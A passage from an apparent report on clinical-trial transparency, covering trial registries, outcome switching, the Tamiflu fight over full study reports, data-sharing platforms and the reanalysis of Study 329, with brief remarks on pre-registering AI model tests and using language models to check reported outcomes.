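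Two explanations remain. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The later trials also relied less on surrogate outcomes, such as blood pressure or artery width, which are often easier to improve than survival. By a rough sorting of the paper's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used them, compared with 4 of the later 25. This shift does not explain the drop in successful trials, because among those that measured deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

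The larger problem is that none of the trials before 2000 were registered and all of the later ones were, so the data cannot separate the effect of the registry from anything else that changed around that year. The registry's role is also smaller than it first appears. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, so their investigators must have registered them partway through or near the end. Late registration could still stop someone from switching the outcome after seeing the results, but it could not have shaped the original plan. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design does not allow causal conclusions and that the pattern may not extend to industry-run trials.

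The drop is too large to dismiss as chance, and fixing the outcome in advance probably accounts for some of it. These 55 trials cannot show how much was due to the registry and how much to stricter trial practice generally. It is equally unclear how much each contributed to the later improvement in the publication of antidepressant trials.

### Choices in designing a registry

Anyone who sets up a registry for another kind of product has to decide what developers must enter, when, who checks the entries, what to exempt and what a breach will cost. The three medical schemes made different choices:

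| | Journal editors (2005) | United States (2007 law, 2016 rule) | European Union (from 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to register | Before the first patient enrolls | Within 21 days after the first patient enrolls | Before the trial begins |
| When results are due | No duty | One year after primary completion | One year after the trial ends |
| Main cost of a breach | The journals reject the article | Possible fine, after a notice and 30 days | Penalties set by each country |

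A registry entry has to define the primary outcome as specifically as a good protocol does and state the planned number of participants. The registry must also keep old versions of each entry, since otherwise a developer could change an entry without leaving evidence.

The American grace period of 21 days for registration does little harm in a drug trial that takes two years. It would defeat the purpose of a registry of crash tests, or of automated tests on an AI model, because the developer could run the test, look at the result and then decide whether to register. Quick tests should have to be registered before they are run, with evidence other than the developer's word of when each test took place.

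Checking takes a lot of work when the rules are complicated. The National Library of Medicine reviews the quality of posted results, but the FDA has to decide, one file at a time, whether the law covers a trial. A simpler rule that covered every trial would include some unimportant studies but save much of that work. It also helps if the regulator has requested a particular study, because the developer then knows that the agency is waiting for a specific answer. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes research on studies that the FDA had requested when it approved a drug. Developers had completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and had published the great majority of the results.

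Exemptions deserve particular suspicion in a registry meant for safety. Phase 1 trials are the first to test a drug in humans, so they may reveal early signs of harm. The case for exempting them is that they are small, commercially sensitive and provide little evidence of whether a drug works. A regulator could let developers keep the results confidential for a few years but require them to register the trials, so that the registry includes every trial.

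A large fine is a weak deterrent if nobody expects to pay it. The journal editors had no inspectors and could not fine anyone, but registrations rose by nearly three-quarters in five months because researchers wanted to publish and the editors controlled access to the journals. The National Institutes of Health has similar leverage because it can withhold grants from researchers who have not reported earlier trials, as the campaign group UAEM notes. A regulator could refuse to review a product until the developer had posted every overdue result for it, much as IQWiG declined to reach a verdict on reboxetine. Withholding results may also cost companies money in private lawsuits. Greenberg Traurig warns its clients that plaintiffs could use a missing result as evidence that a company concealed a risk.

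## Checking reported outcomes against the trial protocol

A registry can show that a trial took place and that the developer posted results, but those results may not address the question the developer set out to answer. To check, a reviewer has to compare the protocol with the report, one outcome at a time.

### Making the comparison

The reviewer first needs the earliest plan with a reliable date. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked trials in five medical journals. They looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later one with a log of changes. If they found neither, they used the registry entry as it stood before the trial started.

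The current registry entry is a poor substitute for the protocol, because the developer may have revised it. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* examined 122 drug trials. The primary outcome changed between the first and last versions of the registry entry in 87 trials (71%), but between the last version and the article in only 9 (7%). A reviewer who compared the article with the latest entry would have missed most of the changes.

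Next, the reviewer lists every planned outcome with its time point and method of analysis, makes the same list for the report and its appendices, and matches the two. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company tests an asthma inhaler for a year:

| Outcome | In the protocol | In the article | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe attacks over 52 weeks | Primary | Secondary | Downgraded |
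| Lung function at 12 weeks | Secondary | Primary | Promoted |
| Quality of life at 52 weeks | Secondary | Absent | Missing |
| Quality of life at 12 weeks | Absent | Secondary | New |
| Irregular heartbeat over 52 weeks | Secondary | Secondary | Reported |

The article's main finding is that the inhaler improves lung function at 12 weeks, which may well be true. But the company designed the trial to learn whether the inhaler prevents severe attacks over a year, and that result now appears among the secondary outcomes.

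The change in the date of the quality-of-life measurement produces two entries, because each time point counts as a separate outcome. Treating different time points as the same outcome can make a missing result look reported. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) told journalists that a hepatitis C trial had reported a four-week result that COMPare had listed as missing. According to Goldacre and colleagues, the plan called for a test four weeks after treatment ended, but the editors had pointed to results from the fourth week of treatment.

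Even the last row should be checked. The protocol may have specified an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts each patient in the group they were assigned to. If the article counts only patients who kept using the inhaler, it may leave out those who stopped because their heartbeat became irregular.

Many trial plans are too vague to check reported outcomes against. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) examined 538 outcomes that investigators had registered before their trials began, and judged only 12.8% of them completely defined. For most outcomes, the investigators did not specify whether they would analyze a score as a number or sort patients into categories, such as improved and not improved.

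### How often outcomes change

Ethics committees keep protocols for the trials they approve, whatever the results. Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) used the files of the committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark for *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*. They found 274 protocols for randomized trials from 1994 and 1995 and traced published articles for 102 of the trials.

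Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome in either document, 51 (62%) had at least one that was changed, added or omitted. Investigators downgraded a planned primary outcome in 26 trials, left one out in 20, promoted a lesser outcome to primary in 12, and introduced an entirely new one in 11. Some trials had several of these changes. The investigators acknowledged none of them in their articles.

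Asking the investigators did little to reveal unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who answered a questionnaire, 42 said they had none, although the documents for all 42 trials showed otherwise.

Other studies have found lower rates. A 2015 review of 27 studies, cited by Goldacre and colleagues, found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found such discrepancies in 8 of 45 trials (18%), but it compared articles with the final registry entry and so could not detect earlier changes.

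Investigators still commonly change trial outcomes after registration. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest registry entries for 54 trials. In 26 (48%), the investigators had added, removed, reclassified or substantially redefined a primary outcome. They had changed outcomes in 51 trials if smaller changes are counted, and in about 90% of those they disclosed no change in either the registry or the article.

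The 48% is better read as the share of trials that need an explanation than as the share with biased results. Almost all the changes entered the registry after primary data collection had ended, which is suspicious, but the date of an edit does not show when the investigators decided on the change. The most common type of change was a clarification, and the two reviewers initially disagreed about how serious the changes were in about a quarter of the trials.

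### Whether the changes favor the product

Among the 51 Danish trials with a changed primary outcome, the changes favored statistically significant results in 16, favored nonsignificant results in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the rest. This is weak evidence that investigators switched to whichever outcome succeeded, although Chan and colleagues often lacked the results for the omitted outcomes.

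They found clearer bias in how completely articles reported each outcome. They called an outcome fully reported if the article gave enough data to combine it with the results of other trials. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant benefit outcomes as for nonsignificant ones. If articles fully reported half of the nonsignificant outcomes, for example, they would fully report 71% of the significant ones.

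The odds ratio for harms was 4.7, but it came from only 18 trials and had a confidence interval of 1.8 to 12.0. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* found ratios of 2.0 for benefits and 1.9 for harms, so 4.7 may be too high.

The ratio for harms does not show that investigators hid dangerous side effects, since a significant difference in harm could favor either treatment. Incomplete reporting of nonsignificant harms is still a safety problem, because a small trial will rarely show a significant increase in a rare side effect. A reviewer can detect the increase by combining several trials, but only if each trial's figures are reported.

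The gabapentin case provides stronger evidence of changes that favored the product, because internal documents contained results that the articles left out. The FDA approved gabapentin in 1993 as an additional treatment for certain seizures, but doctors prescribed it widely for other conditions. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, a Pfizer subsidiary, paid $430 million to settle charges that it had promoted the drug for unapproved uses, according to NEJM Clinician. Lawsuits made the company's protocols and research reports public.

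Swaroop Vedula and colleagues (2009) used these documents to study 21 company-funded trials of gabapentin for migraine, bipolar disorder and pain. They compared the plans with 12 published reports and found different primary outcomes in eight, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. The protocols for the published trials named 21 primary outcomes. The reports omitted six of these, presented four as secondary outcomes, and introduced 12 new primary outcomes. When a trial had failed on its planned primary outcome, the company either did not publish it in full or published it with a different primary outcome.

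Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors and objected, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, that the study grew out of a report written for litigation. Some of the researchers had been involved in the case, which is a reason to check their work, but the comparison rests on documents that other people can read. A more serious limitation is that people sue over drugs they already suspect, so the gabapentin case cannot show how often companies in general report outcomes selectively.

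Broader samples show the same pattern, though less strongly. Prieto and colleagues cite a study of trials in high-impact journals in which 54 of 82 major discrepancies (66%) favored significant results. They also cite a 2019 study of 389 trials in which trials with a changed primary outcome reported larger effects.

### Asking journals to correct the record

COMPare tested whether journals would correct outcome switching once someone pointed it out. The team checked every trial that five leading journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. At least three people reviewed each trial, and the work took one to seven hours per trial. If an article departed from the plan without declaring the change, the team sent the journal a short letter listing the discrepancies.

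| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *NEJM* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. This figure overstates the problem, since one missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter and the average trial had planned 12. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome. The team did not test whether the changes made the treatments look better.

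All five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT, a guideline that tells authors to report every planned outcome and explain any changes. NEJM replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and did not have space for every outcome. Lack of space is a weak excuse, because articles in the five journals added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. NEJM also said that any interested reader could compare the documents, but doing so takes several hours.

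*JAMA* said that errors in registry entries were mainly a matter for the people who run the registries. *The Lancet* published most of the letters, after an average delay of 150 days, and left the trials' investigators to answer them. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction for one trial. *Annals* published the letters online but warned readers not to rely on COMPare's assessments.

The team had an obvious stake in these disputes, but it published its worksheet for every trial and knew of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded.

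### Telling a legitimate change from a switch

The *Annals* editors had a better argument as well. They said that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor or wrong, and that specifying them in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right that investigators sometimes need to change a plan. A rigid rule would force them to keep a measure after learning that it does not work. CONSORT does not forbid changes, though, so long as the report declares them. A reviewer can accept a change if it meets three conditions:

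1. The investigators made it before unblinding, the point at which they learn which patients received which treatment, and a dated document proves this.
2. The report declares the change and identifies the original outcome.
3. The reason does not depend on the results. Chan and colleagues give two examples: a practical obstacle that prevents the measurement, and new evidence that the measure is unreliable.

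Suppose the inhaler company had amended its protocol before unblinding because the combined number of severe attacks in both groups had become too small for a comparison. If the article explained this, the switch to lung function would be legitimate, although the trial could no longer show much about severe attacks. If the company made the same switch after seeing that the inhaler did not prevent attacks, the switch would fail the test even if lung function were the better measure.

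Trials without blinding are harder to judge because investigators can see the results as they accumulate. In these trials, a reviewer should check whether any change to the planned outcomes was made before the first outcome data came in.

Declaring a change made after unblinding is honest, but the company could still have picked the new outcome because its result was favorable. The reviewer should ask for the result on the original outcome, judge the trial by that, and treat the new finding as needing confirmation in another trial. COMPare was more lenient and accepted any declared change without judging the reason, but only about 14% of the new outcomes in the articles it checked had been declared.

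Regulators are better placed than journal readers to apply the test. Ying and colleagues note that the FDA requires approval before investigators make certain changes, including changes to primary outcomes, so the agency should have a dated request to consult.

### Automating the comparison

Few people make these comparisons by hand. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of medical journal reviewers in which only 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry information in the previous two years. Language models could do much of this checking.

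Ying and colleagues had three models compare early registry entries with the latest ones for 150 trials. The system found 96.1% of the missing outcomes, 97.9% of the added ones and every change between primary and secondary status. Checking a trial cost between $0.13 and $1.80, depending on the model. The detection rates may be somewhat inflated because the graders could see one model's answers as they worked. The task was also easier than checking an article, because a registry entry lists its outcomes under fixed headings, while an article may define a single outcome partly in the methods and partly in the results or a table.

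Deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome can be difficult. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested small, freely available models on 2,496 pairs of planned and reported outcomes. The best combination of models classified 90% of pairs correctly, but a program that called every pair different would have scored 79%. About a quarter of the pairs the models labeled as matching were actually different, an error that would let a switched outcome go undetected. About one in ten of the models' explanations contained invented material.

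RegCheck is designed to make such errors easy to catch. The user chooses what to compare, such as the outcomes or the sample size, and the software finds the relevant passages in the registration and the article. A language model then judges whether the passages agree, and the report shows them beside the model's verdict so the user can check it. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating the tool.

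None of these systems can determine whether the investigators had a good reason for a change or had already seen the results. A regulator can require the developer to answer both questions for every mismatch and supply the dated documents. This would take less work than COMPare's method, in which the team had to be nearly certain of each discrepancy before writing to a journal.

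## Obtaining full study reports: the Tamiflu case

A reviewer needs both a trial's report and its protocol to compare the outcomes with the plan. Independent researchers had neither for most of the trials supporting the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu). Roche, the manufacturer, had run ten trials that supported the drug's best-known benefit, but only two had appeared in full in journals. Researchers needed about four years to get the complete reports, and by then governments had spent billions of dollars stockpiling the drug.

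### What a clinical study report contains

A clinical study report has the basic parts of a journal article, plus the protocol, the statistical analysis plan, blank copies of the forms on which doctors recorded their findings, and long tables of results. Some also include certificates that list the ingredients of the placebo. Roche's reports on oseltamivir averaged about 1,300 pages.

According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, IQWiG, the German institute that assessed reboxetine, checked how well different documents covered 12 basic items, such as the primary outcome and adverse events. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, registry reports on 51% and journal articles on 46%. IQWiG did not have all three documents for every trial, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

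In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) list what they learned about oseltamivir only from the full study reports. In some trials, for example, patients had serious adverse events that the published articles did not mention.

The company's documents also showed that clinics in Roche's trials enrolled patients only during a local flu outbreak, which the articles did not mention. As a result, 68% of the patients in the ten trials had influenza, according to *Neuraminidase inhibitors* (Doshi, 2009). Over a whole flu season in the United States, only about 14% of patients tested have it. Oseltamivir does not work against other viruses, according to its labels, so a doctor who prescribed it for every patient with a fever and a cough would see less benefit than the articles suggested.

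### How one pooled analysis shaped the stockpiles

The FDA approved oseltamivir in 1999 but considered its benefits modest. The agency required the label to state that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. In 2000 it told Roche that an advertised claim of a 45% reduction in secondary infections was "false or misleading".

In 2003 Kaiser and colleagues pooled the ten trials and reached a much more favorable conclusion. Among patients with influenza, 4.6% of those on oseltamivir developed a chest complication that led to antibiotics, compared with 10.3% on placebo. Hospital admissions were also lower with oseltamivir, at 0.7% compared with 1.7%. Roche had paid for the analysis, employed some of its authors and sponsored all ten trials.

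Governments began stockpiling the drug in 2004 and 2005 because they feared bird flu. The American and British pandemic plans both cited the pooled analysis and assumed that treatment would cut hospital admissions by about half (Jefferson and Doshi, 2014, *Multisystem failure*). Worldwide sales eventually passed $18 billion, half of it from government stockpiles (Medical Xpress, 2017). In *Tamiflu*, journalist Andrew Jack (2014) cautions against reading this as a simple story of corporate greed. He argues that the drug, though a blockbuster in hindsight, could easily have become a commercial and public health disaster.

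American and Japanese regulators never approved the claim that oseltamivir reduced complications of influenza. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved it, although it had only partial reports of the trials. On its websites, Roche told American readers that the drug had not been proven to affect pneumonia, but told global readers that it reduced complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia by 67%.

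Cochrane's reviewers accepted the claim too. Their 2006 review concluded that oseltamivir reduced complications, and that conclusion depended on the pooled analysis.

### Four years of requests

During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the British government commissioned Cochrane to update its review. On July 14 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese pediatrician, sent the reviewers a comment pointing out that their finding on complications came from Kaiser's analysis alone, and that eight of the ten trials in that analysis were unpublished or had appeared only as abstracts. He challenged the reviewers to appraise those eight trials themselves.

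They could not, because they had never seen them. Tom Jefferson, who led the team, wrote to the authors of the pooled analysis. They replied that they no longer had the files and referred him to Roche, which gave a series of answers over the next 18 months:

| Date | Roche's answer | The reviewers' objection |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | It would share data under a confidentiality agreement | They would have to keep the data secret, and even the existence of the agreement |
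| October 2009 | Another group was starting a similar analysis | Two groups could use the same data |
| December 2009 | It would release full reports "within the coming days" | It released 3,195 pages, with no report complete |
| August 2010 | It doubted the reviewers' independence | It did not respond when asked for specifics |
| January 2011 | The reviewers had all the data they needed | They did not have the protocols and their amendments |
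| April 2011 | Detailed review was a job for regulators | Independent researchers also assess benefits and harms |

The reviewers did not realize at first that the December release was incomplete, and in March 2010 Roche believed they were satisfied with it. Ten reports of average length would have run to about 13,000 pages, four times what Roche had sent. Clinical study reports follow a standard structure, so a reviewer can catch such gaps early by checking each file against its table of contents.

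At least one of Roche's conditions was reasonable. It asked to see the team's analysis plan before releasing more trials. Doshi and colleagues accepted this as fair, because a plan also stops reviewers from picking which results to report. They sent the plan in December 2010 but still did not get the reports.

The team tried the EMA next. Its 2011 freedom of information request produced more than 20,000 pages from 16 reports, but 15 of the reports were incomplete. The agency had apparently never asked Roche for the rest. Roche could therefore accurately say that it had made its full data "available" to regulators, even though a major regulator did not have them. According to a commentary on the BMJ's blog, Roche confirmed that the World Health Organization (WHO) did not have the full data either.

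In October 2012 the *BMJ* began publishing the team's correspondence with Roche and the health agencies. The WHO continued to defend the drug, and its spokesman told reporters there was "substantive evidence" that the drug could hinder progression to pneumonia, according to Medical Xpress (2012). In 2013 GlaxoSmithKline, which makes a similar drug, zanamivir (Relenza), dropped its demand for a contract and sent 30 full reports. Roche then released 77. The publicity probably helped, though the companies' reasons for changing their minds are not public.

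### What the full reports showed

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) is based on these 107 reports and regulators' comments rather than journal articles. Its main analysis included 20 trials of oseltamivir with 9,623 participants and 26 trials of zanamivir with 14,628.

Adults who took oseltamivir began to feel better 16.8 hours sooner than those on placebo, after 6.3 days instead of 7. Otherwise healthy children improved 29 hours sooner, but children with asthma had no measurable benefit. The drug also prevented symptoms in about one in seven people who took it after someone in their household caught the flu.

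The results for complications and harms looked very different from those of 2003:

| Outcome | Pooled analysis (2003) | Cochrane review of adults (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 59% lower | No significant difference |
| Chest complications | 55% fewer that led to antibiotics | Reported pneumonia lower by 1 percentage point; no significant difference in bronchitis |
| Nausea | Not reported | Higher by 3.7 percentage points |
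| Vomiting | Not reported | Higher by 4.6 percentage points |

For every 1,000 adults treated with Tamiflu, about 10 fewer would have a reported case of pneumonia, while 37 more would feel nauseated and 46 more would vomit.

The result for hospital admissions is imprecise. The relative risk (the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo) was 0.92, with a confidence interval of 0.57 to 1.50, so oseltamivir could have changed admissions by anywhere from a 43% reduction to a 50% increase. The drug may still have an effect, but this result gives little support to pandemic plans that assumed admissions would fall by half. The trials also could not show whether the drug saves lives, since only 13 of the more than 24,000 participants died.

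The pneumonia result is weaker evidence for the drug than it appears, because none of the trials defined pneumonia. Most relied on patients to report their own complications, and no oseltamivir treatment trial reported effects on pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. In half of the trials, complications were not a planned outcome. Jefferson and Doshi quote a Roche representative who told a 2013 meeting, "To be honest, we weren't that stringent at the time."

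The analysis included only 66 cases of pneumonia among 4,452 adults, so a loose definition could have changed the result substantially. If the two groups had been the same size, the reported relative risk of 0.55 would mean about 23 cases on oseltamivir and 43 on placebo. If ten of the placebo cases were really bronchitis, the count would be 23 against 33, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the reduction was not significant.

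Errors in diagnosis might also have favored the drug. In 11 of the oseltamivir trials, the placebo looked different from the real capsule, so some patients may have guessed what they were taking. Patients who believe they are taking the drug may be less likely to report a bad cough as pneumonia.

The full reports confirmed the earlier Cochrane finding that oseltamivir shortened symptoms. The team had withdrawn its support for the complications claim in 2009, before it had any full reports, because it could not check the unpublished trials. The full reports showed that the trials could not have settled the question even if Roche had published them all, because nobody had defined what to count as a complication. They also gave a clearer picture of the harms, including about one extra case of psychiatric problems for every 94 people who took oseltamivir to prevent flu.

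### What the two sides disagree about

Roche called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate" in a statement quoted in Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. Dobson and colleagues (2015) then analyzed individual participant data from Roche's trials and declared that Roche had funded the work. They found a larger benefit than the Cochrane team had, and fewer complications among patients who took the drug.

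Much of the disagreement about symptoms comes from which patients each team counted. The Cochrane team used an intention-to-treat analysis, which included everyone in the trials, whether or not they had influenza. Dobson and colleagues focused on patients with confirmed influenza. If the drug helps only infected patients, and 68% of patients are infected, an average gain of 16.8 hours for everyone works out to about 25 hours for the infected. That fits the "up to 1 day" on which both sides broadly agree, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2016).

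There are reasons both to analyze only infected patients and to analyze everyone in the trials. A doctor whose patient has tested positive for flu wants to know how well the drug works in infected people. But the trials identified some infections by a rise in antibodies after treatment had begun, and Jefferson and colleagues found that patients on oseltamivir were 8% less likely to show a fourfold rise. If the drug suppresses antibodies, some infected patients who took it would be misclassified as uninfected, and the patients still counted as infected would no longer form two randomly assigned groups. An error of that size probably has little effect on the average duration of symptoms, but it could matter more for hospital admissions, which involve only 1% or 2% of patients.

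Individual patient data are of limited help in assessing complications. Researchers can use them to recalculate how many patients had a doctor's note of pneumonia or a prescription for antibiotics, but cannot use them to confirm pneumonia on a chest X-ray if nobody took one. Unlike the Cochrane team, Dobson and colleagues treated these records as good enough to measure an effect.

The two sides also disagree about whether studies without random assignment can show that oseltamivir prevents deaths. Fierce Pharma reported that a Roche-funded analysis of 29,234 hospital patients with swine flu found that drugs of this class reduced the risk of death by 19%, and by half if treatment started within two days of the first symptoms. Jefferson and Doshi object that such studies can favor the drug even if it has no effect. A patient who dies a few hours after reaching the hospital may never get a dose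 and so count as an untreated death, while anyone who receives the drug on the third day must have survived until then. Researchers can adjust for this bias, but Jefferson and Doshi found that many had not.

Later trials in outpatients support the skeptics on hospital admissions. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (2023) pooled trials with about 3,400 more patients than earlier analyses and found little or no effect on admissions. Every patient included had laboratory-confirmed influenza, the group in which Roche's side expects the drug to work, so this is strong evidence against the larger claim. The industry-sponsored trials alone suggested a reduction, but they detected the virus by culture, whereas newer tests may pick up milder cases that have less room to improve.

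In 2024 the WHO conditionally recommended oseltamivir for severe influenza but advised against it for milder cases. A government could therefore still have reason to stockpile the drug for hospital patients, but the evidence for doing so is weaker than its planners assumed in 2005.

### The lawsuit and the rules that followed

In 2014 Jefferson sued Roche under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. He alleged that Roche had misled the government into buying $1.4 billion of Tamiflu. Crowell & Moring's *FCA Suit Alleging Manufacturer Fraudulently Induced HHS to Stockpile $1.4B of Tamiflu* (2020) reports that a federal judge allowed the case to proceed in September 2020. The judge had to decide only whether the allegations were plausible. Bloomberg Law's *Hoffmann-La Roche Whistleblower Drops Tamiflu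 Fraud Suit* (2023) reports that Jefferson asked to drop the suit in July 2023 and Roche agreed, so the case ended without a verdict. The suit gave Jefferson a financial stake in the dispute, although he filed it after his team had published both the review and the reports behind it.

Regulators have since made it easier to get study reports. Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the EMA publishes the clinical reports in new drug applications after it has made its decision. It removes personal details and information it accepts as commercially confidential, and does not publish individual patients' records. The agency suspended the policy in 2018, around the time it moved from London to Amsterdam, with an exception for COVID-19 products. It resumed publication in September 2023, beginning with drugs that contain a new active substance.

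Canada's rules resulted partly from the same campaign. Health Canada, the national regulator, had told Doshi he could see reports on Tamiflu and several other products only if he signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2018 a federal court found that condition unreasonable. Since 2019 Health Canada has published clinical information after deciding on a drug, redacting personal details and a narrow category of business information. It also accepts requests for older files, which matters because most drugs now in use predate both policies.

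Reports published after the decision come too late for outsiders to influence an approval, but they can still inform later purchases and treatment guidelines. A regulator can also publish only the reports it has. If Policy 0070 had existed when the EMA approved oseltamivir in 2002, the agency would have published the same incomplete reports that Jefferson's team received in 2011. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require a complete report for every trial on the developer's list and, before starting its review, check that each report contains the protocol, its amendments and the outcome definitions.

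## Reanalysing the sponsor's data independently

A full study report contains the developer's calculations and its decisions about how to classify what happened to each patient. To check those decisions, an outsider needs the individual participant data, and sometimes the forms doctors filled in during the trial.

### How researchers get the data

Three platforms handle many of the requests for data from company trials. Yale University launched the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project in 2011, and Johnson & Johnson sponsored about 95% of the trials it offers, according to The Publication Plan's *Successes and challenges in data sharing* (2020). ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com has listed trials from a dozen companies, including GlaxoSmithKline, Roche and Novartis. Vivli, the largest of the three, listed 8,711 studies on October 1, 2026.

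The procedure is similar on all three platforms. A researcher submits a proposal, reviewers judge its scientific merit, and the researcher's institution signs a contract on how it will use the data. The researcher then usually works in a secure environment on the platform's own computers and takes away results but not patients' records. Vivli's *Data Request Overview* states that researchers can download data only with permission.

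The platforms differ in who can refuse. At YODA, the Yale team decides, and it turns down requests made for lawsuits or commercial purposes. At Vivli, each company sets the requirements for reviewing requests for its own data. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com uses an independent panel, and when Eli Lilly joined, it promised to take no part in the panel's decisions, according to CenterWatch. The company can still object before a proposal reaches the panel, for example because the researcher might be a competitor. The platform's *Metrics* page shows how many proposals had passed each stage by April 2024:

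| Stage | Who can stop the request | Proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | | 757 |
| Requirements check | Platform staff or the company | 593 |
| Scientific review | Independent panel | 484 |
| Data-sharing agreement | The company or the researcher's institution | 384 |
| Preparation of the data | The company | 374 |
| Publication | The researcher or a journal | 129 |

In all, 117 proposals failed the requirements check or the panel's review, although the panel invited some of those researchers to resubmit. Nearly twice as many (218) ended because the researchers withdrew or stopped replying. Some of them may have given up because of delays. Only four proposals submitted in 2021 had a recorded time from submission to access, and the median was five months.

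Vivli had received 2,233 data requests by October 2026. It had approved 1,054 and denied 281, and researchers had withdrawn 865. The shared data had led to 646 papers. YODA offers data from more than 500 trials and has produced 215 papers from 166 projects, according to YSPH-DSDE's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, a Yale guide to the project.

Few of these papers check the original result. Researchers mostly want the data for new questions, such as whether a drug works better in older patients. At one US government repository, only 2 of 172 requests with a published description were to reanalyze a trial's primary outcome. A large number of approved requests therefore doesn't show that anyone has checked the trials.

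### Study 329

Study 329 is the paroxetine trial that figured in New York's 2004 lawsuit against GlaxoSmithKline. Between 1994 and 1998, 12 North American centers treated 275 adolescents with major depression. For eight weeks, patients took paroxetine (Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The 2001 article, whose first author was the psychiatrist Martin Keller, concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents.

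In 2013 a group of researchers started the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) initiative. They asked companies to publish their missing trials and correct misleading articles, and encouraged independent teams to do the work if the companies would not. GlaxoSmithKline did not offer to correct Study 329, so seven researchers reanalyzed it.

The protocol had two primary outcomes, the change in a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale and the proportion of patients who responded to treatment. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) found no significant difference on either. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6 points. The protocol had set 4 points as clinically meaningful.

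The team's calculations matched the company's internal report, and even the 2001 article reported nonsignificant p-values for both primary outcomes. The article's favorable conclusion depended on four other measures that were not in the protocol. The internal report contained comparisons on 28 variables, enough for one or two to be significant by chance. A group of patients that does well on one depression scale will also often do well on others.

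The original investigators said they had added these measures before unblinding because child psychiatrists had come to doubt the Hamilton scale. That could be a legitimate reason. The internal report referred to an analysis plan written about two months before unblinding, but Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GlaxoSmithKline for the plan and never received it. Without it, the trial has to be judged on its original outcomes, and it failed on those.

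### Recoding the harms

A careful reader with the protocol and the article could therefore have reached the same conclusion about the drug's benefits without any patient data. That was not possible for the harms, because the article's figures depended on how the company had translated doctors' notes into standard terms.

For a suicidal act or thought recorded by a doctor, the company's coding dictionary had the term "emotional lability", which could also describe a patient who cried easily. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original words with MedDRA, the dictionary the FDA now uses, which has specific terms for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. An assistant copied the doctors' words into spreadsheets, leaving out the drug names, then one researcher chose the codes and another checked them.

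The team then compared the company's lists with the case report forms, the records doctors had filled in for each patient. GlaxoSmithKline provided all 275 forms, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote computer system so slow that effectively one person did the reading. She reviewed 93 forms, from the 85 patients who had left the trial early and 8 others already known to have become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing.

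Even so, the forms contained adverse events missing from the company's lists: 23 on paroxetine, 17 on imipramine and 10 on placebo. About half of those on paroxetine were psychiatric. The reviewer had read more forms from the paroxetine group than from the placebo group (31 against 22), but that does not explain the whole gap, since she found 0.74 unlisted events per paroxetine form and 0.45 per placebo form.

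After the recoding, 11 patients on paroxetine had engaged in suicidal or self-harming behavior, compared with one on placebo, according to a statement by team member Jon Jureidini quoted by IFLScience. The groups were similar in size (93 and 87 patients). If paroxetine made no difference, 12 cases would be split at least this unevenly by chance in about one in 200 trials.

### The replies and the journal

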